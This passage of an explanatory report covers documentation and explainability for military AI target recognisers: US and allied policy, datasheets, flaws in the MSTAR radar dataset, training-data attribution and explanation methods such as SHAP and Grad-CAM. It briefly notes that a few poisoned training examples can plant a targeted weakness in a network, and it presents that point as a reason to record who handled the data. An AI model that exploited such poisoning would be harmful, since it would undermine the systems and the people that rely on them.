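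The status of the 2020 principles is also unclear. Neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 withdraws, replaces or names them. But Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and the president ordered a similar revision to match the memorandum. Either revision could alter or retire the principles without much notice. For AI in weapons, the 2023 directive also reprints all five principles and makes them binding on the department's components for as long as it remains in force. "Equitable" looks more likely to be changed or dropped than "Traceable", because the strategy opposes "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", while nothing in either document conflicts with keeping good records.

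### What Congress has written into law

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, in force since 18 December 2025, is the firmest source of documentation duties because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute. The main provision is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a copy from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. It requires the department to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include requirements for documenting how developers made a model, procedures for testing it, and "compliance with ethical principles". Congress did not specify which principles, so if the department dropped its 2020 principles, the team would need to find others.

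The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A targeting platform used at several headquarters would probably qualify. A recogniser built into one type of munition might not, because few people use it directly.

Three other sections bear on records:

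- Congress must hear of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, or a directive that succeeds it, within 30 days. The notice has to give the rationale, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. A waiver from the Barrier Removal Board might escape this duty if the department argued that the board had not acted "under" the directive.
- The department must write a cybersecurity policy for AI with standards for auditing and monitoring, under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The purpose is to protect models from tampering, so an audit of this kind may never ask why a model gave a certain output.
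- The department may not use AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains. A programme can obey this only if it knows where its model came from.

Congress may add more requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next year's defence authorization act would put the review of autonomous weapons into law, with testing requirements and a central store of incident reports, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Senator Adam Schiff has proposed separate design and safety requirements for such weapons in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal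 Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, so none of these proposals is binding yet.

### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021, including one called "Explainability and Traceability". Its text is weaker than its title, requiring AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, but not mentioning individual outputs. Either NATO or a member state may do the checking. The wording on responsibility, which The Cove quotes as "clear human responsibility shall apply", is firmer. The principles are political commitments that each ally carries out through its own rules.

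The British rules come closer to requiring reasons for a system's outputs. Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 principle of "Understanding", the relevant people must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in the means for them to do so. Joint Service Publication 936, of November 2024, turns the ministry's principles into mandatory instructions for defence teams and requires the larger defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. But the 2022 policy acknowledges that some machine learning is hard to explain fully and lets teams audit either the system or its outputs, so a well-tested system could comply even if nobody can explain how it works.

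The difference would matter in a coalition. A British officer who receives a recommendation from American software is supposed to understand it, but the company that built the software may have no contractual duty to make that possible.

### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for faster fielding on the grounds that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Models keep improving, so a force that spends a year approving one will fight with a tool that makes mistakes its successor would avoid. The White House adds that bureaucracy under earlier administrations kept advanced technology from the forces while competitors deployed theirs with little regard for human oversight. It also says AI can make strikes more precise and spare civilians. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told the news site NOTUS that he expects any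 policy to be out of date within six months (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The pressure has grown since. In a memo of 30 November, officials set 1 October 2027 as the start date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to field cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress passes no legislation for the command.

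Critics fear that testing will suffer. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks to American and allied troops if a rapid rewrite of the directive shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but would like Congress to guarantee the human role in decisions to use force.

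The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets by themselves. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a defence official told the same outlet that under the directive one "has always been in the loop".

The case for speed is strong for a model that summarises reports or drafts orders, where a newer version is usually better and a person can catch many of its errors. It is weaker for a recogniser, because a buyer cannot tell from a later release date whether a new network handles unfamiliar viewing angles better than Shaya's did. The buyer can find out only by testing it on the right images, which takes time.

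Suppliers should be able to provide a description of their training data within days, because they need to know what data they used in order to train the model. For commercial models, the bigger obstacle is probably that companies treat this data as a trade secret. The Pentagon has shown that it will press suppliers hard over contract terms. When Anthropic refused changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could ask for a description of the training data in the same contracts, and may have to once the assessment framework is in place.

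## Recording the training data and the design

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board outlined what the Department of Defense should ask for when an AI system is developed and deployed. During development, the builder would provide the design method, the design documents and the data sources. Once the system is deployed, its operators would keep a history of what it does and who uses it.

### During development

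For data, the Board recommended the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The version for data has about fifty questions, covering why the dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected, cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for, how it is distributed and who maintains it.

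Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, because an awkward answer may change the plan. They oppose filling in the datasheet automatically for the same reason. When they tested an early version with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which were in a separate section. The final version spreads those questions among the others.

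For a radar recogniser, the sheet should say who flew the radar, where, when and why, which vehicles they imaged, who labelled the images and what was later removed. It should also list what the dataset lacks, such as winter flights, because gaps are the hardest part to reconstruct afterwards from the images alone.

Military users also have reason to ask who handled the data, because someone could have poisoned it. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, cite earlier work in which a few poisoned training examples gave a network a targeted weakness. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the datasheet, which already covers some of this.

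A model card does the same job for the trained model. It records the developer, date, version, model type, training method, performance, intended use and limitations, as *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) explains. The design choices belong with it: the list of categories, the starting weights, the rule for updating them, and any processing the software applies to an image before the network receives it. Shaya, for example, rescaled the brightness of every image between its 1st and 99th percentiles. If the software in an aircraft skipped that step, the network would receive images unlike any in its training set, and an engineer who didn't know about the step would struggle to find the fault.

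Neither document identifies the exact files, and Gebru and colleagues say they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or versions. Version control tracks these by giving each state of the code, the data and the weights its own identifier. Engineers often compute the identifier from the contents, so changing a single pixel changes the identifier. An investigator can then establish which data went into the model on a particular drone.

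*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes excluding any training dataset without a datasheet from an organisation's registry. A programme office could easily adopt that rule. But a datasheet contains only its creator's claims about the dataset, and Gebru and colleagues accept that it does not prove what the dataset contains.

### In the field

Once a system is in service, the Board wants logs of who has access to it and with what authority. For some systems it also wants a record of each use and its purpose. Such a record would show, for example, if staff had begun choosing targets with a recogniser the department had approved for counting parked trucks. It could also reveal software that uses the recogniser's output without the developers' knowledge and might fail when they next update the recogniser.

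Some systems keep learning from new data after delivery, and the Board accepts that nobody can trace all of that data. It suggests automatically testing these systems with hypothetical cases throughout their lives and keeping the results. A unit could run the same 200 radar images through its recogniser every Monday and compare the results with the previous week's. This would also show whether a supplier had replaced a fixed model without saying so, provided the new model gave different results for some of the images.

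An after-action review examines what the system did on a real mission, so it needs the data the system received. Small systems in the field have tight weight and power limits, and the Board thinks the trade-off between reviews and storage may need research. MSTAR's pictures of open ground measure 1,700 by 1,400 pixels, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), so each contains as many pixels as 145 of its vehicle images. A drone could save space by keeping only the small image around each detection. Investigators could then review every false alarm, but they could not find the vehicles that the software missed.

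### A datasheet for MSTAR

MSTAR appeared about twenty years before datasheets did. The answers below come from papers by later users, who do not always agree.

- **Motivation:** DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work as part of a programme on target recognition, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023).
- **Collection:** Sandia National Laboratories collected the images in the 1990s, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) records.
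- **Contents:** There are ten vehicle types: the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles, the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Shaya's version has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. The wider release has more than 8,000 images of vehicles, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) counts fifteen targets instead of ten.
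- **Viewing angles:** The images show each vehicle from all sides at intervals of one degree, according to a survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020). The radar's downward angle was 17 degrees for training and 15 for testing, and the wider release adds 30 and 45.
- **Place:** *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality* describes the scenes as flat grassland. The creators of ATRNet-STAR refer to a single grass field, but *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) mentions multiple locations.
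- **Labels and processing:** Each image has one label and shows the vehicle in the centre. The collectors presumably knew what they had parked there, so wrong labels should be rare. Some users convert the files to JPEG, while Shaya took the logarithm of the echo strength, so two networks "trained on MSTAR" may have received different numbers.
- **Redundancies:** Neighbouring views of the same vehicle are nearly identical.
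- **Gaps:** The standard set has no desert, forest or town. Shaya adds that the collection details that might explain the link between vehicle type and background are not public.

Suppose a contractor offers a recogniser that scored 99.1% on this test. The entry on place should make a careful reader ask how well it would work in a desert. The test doesn't measure this, because, as *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR* points out, the background is the same in the training and test images. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition* adds that the standard test also uses the same vehicle serial numbers and configurations as the training set. The network therefore has to recognise a tank it was trained on, seen from two degrees lower, rather than another T-72 with different equipment on its hull. Two degrees is very little compared with the 15-degree gaps that greatly reduced the accuracy of Shaya's networks.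 Because neighbouring views are so alike, the 3,203 test images are equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

The gap in the collection details is the most worrying entry. If the T-72s stood on one patch of grass and the BTR-70s on another, or if the crews imaged them in different weeks, differences in the ground alone could be enough to distinguish the two types. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality* notes that the height, density and water content of grass can all affect radar echoes. A list of where each vehicle stood, and on which day, would show whether the two types differed in location or date.

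These doubts would be justified. On ATRNet-STAR, which covers several kinds of scene, Shaya's network identified 96.8% of vehicles in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. A datasheet would have given a buyer reason to test for such a drop, though it could not have predicted its size. The buyer might still not have run the test. By Shaya's account, researchers warned about MSTAR's shared backgrounds in 2004 and 2005. The 2020 survey listed the problem as a major flaw but still called MSTAR the standard benchmark.

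### Tracing one output to training images

If a recogniser calls a tractor a T-72, its developers may want to know which training images led to the mistake. They could remove one image, retrain the network and see whether the answer changes, then do the same for the other 3,670. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the result without retraining, using a tool from statistics:

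I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training image, t is the image in question and L is the penalty that training tries to reduce. The terms are easiest to read from the right:

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient for the training image. It lists how fast the penalty on that image changes as each weight increases, and so in which direction the image pushes the weights.
- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the Hessian, a table of second derivatives describing how sharply the average penalty over all the training images curves around the final weights. It converts the push into a shift. Where the curve is sharp, the other images hold the weights in place and the shift is small.
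- **∇L(t)ᵀ** converts the shift into a change in the penalty on the image in question, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
- **The minus sign** is there because training moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the penalty.

Removing z from a set of n training images changes the penalty on t by about −I/n. In a network with one weight and 1,000 training images, if ∇L(z) is −0.5, H is 2 and ∇L(t) is −0.4, the influence is −0.1. Removing z would therefore raise the penalty by about 0.0001, so the image helped slightly. If H were 0.5, the effect would be four times as large.

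To investigate the tractor, the developers would calculate its penalty as though "T-72" were the correct label. The images with the most negative influence would then be the ones that contributed most to the mistake. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so readers have to check which convention an analysis follows. Influential images need not resemble the image being investigated, and even those with the same label can make it harder to classify correctly. In a test on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that many of the images that made a particular 7 harder to recognise were also 7s.

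The Hessian requires the most computation. For a network with ten million weights, it has 100 trillion entries, and inverting it would take around 10²¹ operations. Koh and Liang avoided this by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and ∇L(t) directly, through repeated calculations that each take about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The same product can then be used for every training image.

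Their estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple model of handwritten digits. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in deep ones such as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any change to the weights would raise the average penalty. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually stop training before that point, and that the penalty often stays flat or curves downward in some directions as the weights change.

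Sindlinger and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked examples are related to the output. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular feature, and chose cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Then they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the feature. The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for another, which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. When the fact linked two names, such as Paris and France, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of them. An investigator should therefore treat such a list as a set of leads.

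### Replaying the training run

Newer methods drop the assumption about the bowl and follow the training run itself. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, assign each training image a number, which is 1 when the image counts in full and 0 when it is absent. Their software works backwards through each step of training and calculates how a small change to each number would have affected the final output. The result applies to one particular model, so the developers must fix the order of the data and the starting weights.

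To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and repeated this with other random selections. They then compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.25 for older methods. For a language model with about two billion weights that they had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset), it was 0.97. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data.

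Tracing one output takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. Tracing all of MSTAR's test images would therefore require as much computing as roughly 10,000 to 16,000 training runs. Chen and colleagues reduce the computing needed by replaying the training run for a weighted mixture of outputs. From a few such mixtures, their methods, MAGE and SPELL, estimate the influence of every training example on every output. With the same number of replays, each method beat the alternatives at the task they had designed it for. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead nudge a language model towards and away from a text it has generated, then measure how the penalty on each training example changes.

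Replaying a run requires good records of it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, take the make-up of each batch and the size of each step from the training log. The worst mismatch they found between earlier formulas and real training was in the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. The formulas assumed a simple rule, but developers train nearly all modern models with a more elaborate one, AdamW. Correcting this raised the correlation with actual retraining from 0.43 to 0.83 in one test on GPT-2, an older language model. Shaya's paper names AdamW as its optimiser, which anyone tracing a mistake would need to know.

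Long training runs remain a problem. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that were learning arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, some numbers grew too large for the computer to represent, which made 45% of the scores unusable. Even after a repair, the correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for a larger model in windows of 100 steps.

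Even accurate scores for single blocks of text were of little use outside the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings never exceeded 0.09. Patterns across whole types of data did carry over between runs. When the researchers removed the worked examples from the training data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random.

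For a radar recogniser, this suggests asking which site or collection flight led to a mistake, and distrusting claims about a single image. MAGIC might work better on Shaya's network than on a language model trained from scratch, because the network was trained for only about 800 steps, starting from pretrained weights. The developers would still need to check MAGIC's scores by retraining.

### When the supplier withholds the data

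All these methods need the training examples, which suppliers of commercial models usually keep private. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that even a datasheet can create legal risks and accidentally reveal proprietary information.

A buyer can demand a datasheet describing the training data even if the supplier won't share the data itself. The sites, dates, angles and vehicle types were enough to raise doubts about MSTAR, and a supplier can list them without handing over any images. The buyer cannot check the list without seeing the data, so the contract could let an inspector examine the data on the supplier's premises, or a third party could hold a sealed copy for investigators to open after an accident.

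The supplier could also trace outputs itself and report the results. However, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the desired claim. The buyer would be safer specifying in advance which outputs to trace and at least two methods to use.

Testing a system doesn't require the supplier to disclose anything, so the Board's advice to probe systems whose data nobody can trace also applies when a supplier keeps its data secret. The best probes would be new images that the supplier has never seen, taken in the places where the buyer expects to fight. The supplier could also repeat Shaya's experiments with hidden vehicles and hidden ground, and report both scores beside the usual one, as Shaya recommends. Shaya also suggests referring an image to an analyst when its viewing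 angle is far from the nearest training angle for any of the likely vehicle types. The buyer needs only a table of training angles to do this, and a supplier's refusal to provide one is probably a good reason not to buy its target recogniser.

A buyer that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own radar images can document that stage completely and perhaps trace outputs to it. But this tracing doesn't cover the model's earlier training, which can matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues gave matching arithmetic training to two models, one first trained on computer code and the other on web text. The first solved 130 of 200 problems and the second solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic stage was almost perfect for both models, but it could not explain the difference, which came from the earlier data.

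### Turret or grass

Suppose a supplier hands over everything, including the random seed. An investigator rebuilds the network and traces the "T-72" label on the tractor to twenty training images, all showing a T-72 on grass. Each influence score is calculated for a whole image, so it cannot show whether the label came from the turret or the grass.

Lee and colleagues had the same difficulty with a dataset they built themselves. Worked examples were among the most influential data, but they also had the same layout as the test problems. The scores therefore reflected both learning to calculate and learning the format, in unknown proportions.

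Datasheets and training logs cannot separate such cues either. The investigator has to experiment on the finished network, for example by hiding the vehicle in one copy of the image and the ground in another and comparing the scores.

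## How the reasons for one classification are computed

The simplest way to find out which parts of an image a finished network relied on is to hide them in turn, as an investigator might hide first the vehicle and then the ground in the image of the mislabelled tractor. More elaborate methods produce an attribution, which divides the network's score for a category among the parts of the image. Most attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning they are computed for a finished model that was not built to explain itself. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that its own workings are the explanation.

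### Gradients

The calculus used to adjust a network's weights during training can also show how the trained network's score for "T-72" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their method calculates the derivative of a category's raw score z with respect to each pixel xᵢ of an image. It then produces a saliency map the size of the image, with the brightness of each pixel given by |∂z/∂xᵢ|. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, which is quick even for the 16,384 pixels of an MSTAR image.

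A derivative only describes small changes, though. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, and then levels off. For a pixel with a brightness of 2, the derivative is zero and the saliency map is dark, even though blacking out the pixel would cut the score from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to argue for another method, integrated gradients. It compares the image x with a baseline x′, an image that contains no evidence, and adds up the derivatives along the straight line between them:

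attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice the computer moves from the baseline to the image in 20 to 300 steps and calculates the derivative for each pixel at each step. It then averages each pixel's derivatives and multiplies the average by the amount that pixel changed. For the pixel in the example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the pixel's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole score.

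The attributions should add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum, because it will be wrong if the calculation uses too few steps. When they tried the method on a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the network's design.

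For photographs, the suggested baseline is a black image, since it shows no object and usually scores near zero. In a radar image, however, black can mean a shadow. The formula multiplies each pixel's average derivative by its difference from the baseline, and for a shadow pixel that difference is almost nothing. With a black baseline, the shadow will therefore appear to have contributed very little, even if the network relied heavily on its outline. The straight line from the baseline to the image is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) considers curved paths instead. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and they give new conditions under which it is.

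Grad-CAM works from the network's later layers. Each feature map in such a layer is a small grid that shows how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map Aᵏ by the average derivative of the category's score over its Z cells, add the weighted maps together, and set any negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

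heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Computing the heat map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the heat map for "cat" highlights only the cat, whereas the older gradient maps for the two animals looked nearly the same. But the heat map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes. A network that shrinks images by the same factor would produce an 8 by 8 map from an MSTAR image. That map might show that the network relied on the front of a tank, but it could not separate the gun barrel from the ground beside it.

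### LIME

All of these calculations need access to the inside of the network. LIME needs only its scores, so a buyer could run it on a product whose supplier keeps the weights secret. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for an image:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the network's score f for each copy.
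3. Give each copy a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a simple formula g, which adds up one number for each visible patch, by minimising Σ π(f − g)². Limit the formula to a few patches, such as ten.

The patches with the largest positive numbers are the explanation. In 2016, computing an explanation took around ten minutes for one prediction by a large image network. Computers are faster now, but the method still needs many runs of the network. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defaults to 5,000 altered copies for LIME and 50 steps for integrated gradients.

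Because the formula only adds, it cannot represent a network that responds to a turret only when there are tracks beneath it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user. The explanation can also change between runs because the copies are random. *TRACE* (2026) cites work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which repeated runs gave qualitatively different explanations of the same prediction, so two analysts could be shown different patches as the reason the same image was classified as a tank.

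### Shapley values

Hiding regions one at a time gives numbers that don't add up. Suppose a radar image consists of the target T, the shadow S and the clutter C, and a network gives these invented raw scores for "T-72" when only some of them are visible:

| Visible | None | T | S | C | T, S | T, C | S, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

Hiding the target lowers the full score by 6, hiding the shadow lowers it by 2, and hiding the clutter lowers it by 4. These drops add up to 12, although the score can fall by at most 10. When each region is shown alone, the three scores add up to 8.

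In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earn together. Applied to the image, it reveals the regions one at a time, credits each with the points it adds, and averages the credits over every possible order:

| Order of appearance | T adds | S adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, S, C | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| T, C, S | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| S, T, C | 5 | 1 | 4 |
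| S, C, T | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C, T, S | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C, S, T | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **5** | **1.5** | **3.5** |

The general formula groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ_R [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

R is any set of regions that leaves out region i, |R| is the number of regions in R, v(R) is the score when only those regions are visible, and n is the total number of regions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in R come before i. For the target, the sum is ⅓ × (4 − 0) + ⅙ × (6 − 1) + ⅙ × (8 − 3) + ⅓ × (10 − 4) = 5.

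In this example, the target and shadow together score one point more than the sum of their separate scores, and so do the target and clutter. There is no such bonus for the shadow and clutter. Shapley's rule splits each bonus equally between the pair, so the target gets its own 4 points plus two half points, or 5, and the clutter gets its own 3 points plus one half point, or 3.5. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* calculates both the shares and the bonuses for real neural networks that classify radar images.

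Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that only Shapley values have three properties together, among attributions that add up one number per input:

- **Local accuracy:** the shares, plus a starting value, add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent gets nothing.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

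These properties make the division fair, but other reasonable rules divide the same score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one all along the line. Shapley's rule attributes half to each input, because the score stays at 0 unless both rise. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

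Calculating exact Shapley values for three regions requires eight runs of the network. Each further region doubles the number, so 20 regions require about a million runs, and an exact calculation for 16,384 pixels is impossible. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, therefore tests a sample of combinations and fits a formula much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also describes TreeSHAP, a faster version for models made of decision trees.

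These methods also have to replace a hidden region with something. SHAP usually uses values from other examples, which treats the parts of an image as independent. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* that this can create combinations no radar would record. A tank's echo without its shadow could be one, and the network's score for such an image may mean little. They use an image-generating network to keep the altered images realistic. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality* fills hidden regions with faint random noise, partly because shadows are dark.

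### What a commander learns from 35% clutter

In the example, clutter contributes 3.5 of the 10 points, so about a third of the evidence for "T-72" came from the ground. The ground under a parked vehicle is normally unrelated to its type. If the same vehicle moved to a different field, much of that evidence could disappear or count towards another category.

The target is still the largest contributor to the classification, and the 35% is not the chance that the label is wrong. Some of the clutter may be legitimate evidence, such as fresh track marks behind the vehicle. But the commander has good reason to seek confirmation from a source that does not depend on this image, and to ask the staff whether the T-72s in the training data stood on similar ground.

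The shares also explain only one category's score, while the commander probably wants to know why the network answered "T-72" rather than "bulldozer". An analyst can find out by subtracting the bulldozer's shares from the tank's. If the clutter also added 3 points to the bulldozer's score, it contributed only half a point to the tank's lead, and the 35% is less worrying than it looked. If it added nothing to the bulldozer's score, the clutter may be why the network answered "T-72".

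### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would alter the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand, contest or change automated decisions about them. Given an input x, a computer searches for the closest input x′, measured by a distance d(x, x′), that the model labels differently. It must run the model again for each x′ it tries. For a rejected loan applicant, the explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had $1,000 less debt.

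Suppose the network in the radar example also gives "bulldozer" a raw score of 7, whichever regions are visible. Hiding the shadow leaves "T-72" ahead at 8, but hiding the clutter lowers the "T-72" score to 6, so the label changes to "bulldozer". An officer may find "without the grass, the label would be bulldozer" easier to act on than a list of shares.

The smallest change that gives an image a different label is often useless as an explanation. It can be a tiny, carefully designed alteration spread over many pixels, which does not show what the network relied on. The search therefore has to be limited to changes that mean something to a person, such as removing a barrel. Even then, somebody must decide how to compare removing a barrel with adding a bulldozer blade. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar point about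 loans, where the "minimal" change may differ from one applicant to another.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that counterfactuals are among the most useful explanations for anyone who wants to game a model. In war, the enemy could use a list of them as instructions for camouflage.

### Prototypes and named concepts

During training, a prototype network selects image parts that are typical of each category, such as the head of a blue jay, to serve as prototypes. Its final stage measures how closely each part of a new image resembles each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarities to get the category's score. Rudin, who helped develop this design, stresses that these comparisons are the actual computation, so no second model has to approximate it. A radar version could show an officer which training image of a turret most resembled part of the vehicle being classified.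 According to *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025), prototype networks can be slow, and some learn parts that do not match what people perceive.

A concept bottleneck model scores an image for named features, or concepts, and then chooses a category from those scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives each category a list of ones and zeros showing which concepts it should have, and picks the category whose list is closest to the scores.

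In an invented example, a network scores a vehicle 0.9 for "turret", 0.8 for "tracks" and 0.4 for "long barrel". A tank should have all three, so the mismatches are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.9 in total. A bulldozer has only tracks, so its mismatches are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, or 1.5 in total. The answer is "tank" because its total is smaller. The barrel accounts for two-thirds of that total, so an analyst knows to check for it in another image. Either kind of model takes about as much computation to run as an ordinary network. The extra work comes earlier, when people have to label the concepts.

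### Which methods people use

Most of these methods are nearly a decade old or older, and people still use them. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual tool called DiCE among the common methods. Of 15 language-software specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods. SHAP was also the most used method in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), with 17 studies to Grad-CAM's seven.

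Grad-CAM is more popular for images. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that it was the most common method for brain scans in two earlier surveys, and *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026), a study of malaria detection, uses it alongside LIME and SHAP. Radar researchers use the same methods, and Hu and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SHAP on MSTAR. Researchers have to test separately whether the methods are correct, because popularity does not establish that.

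### Rudin's case for interpretable models

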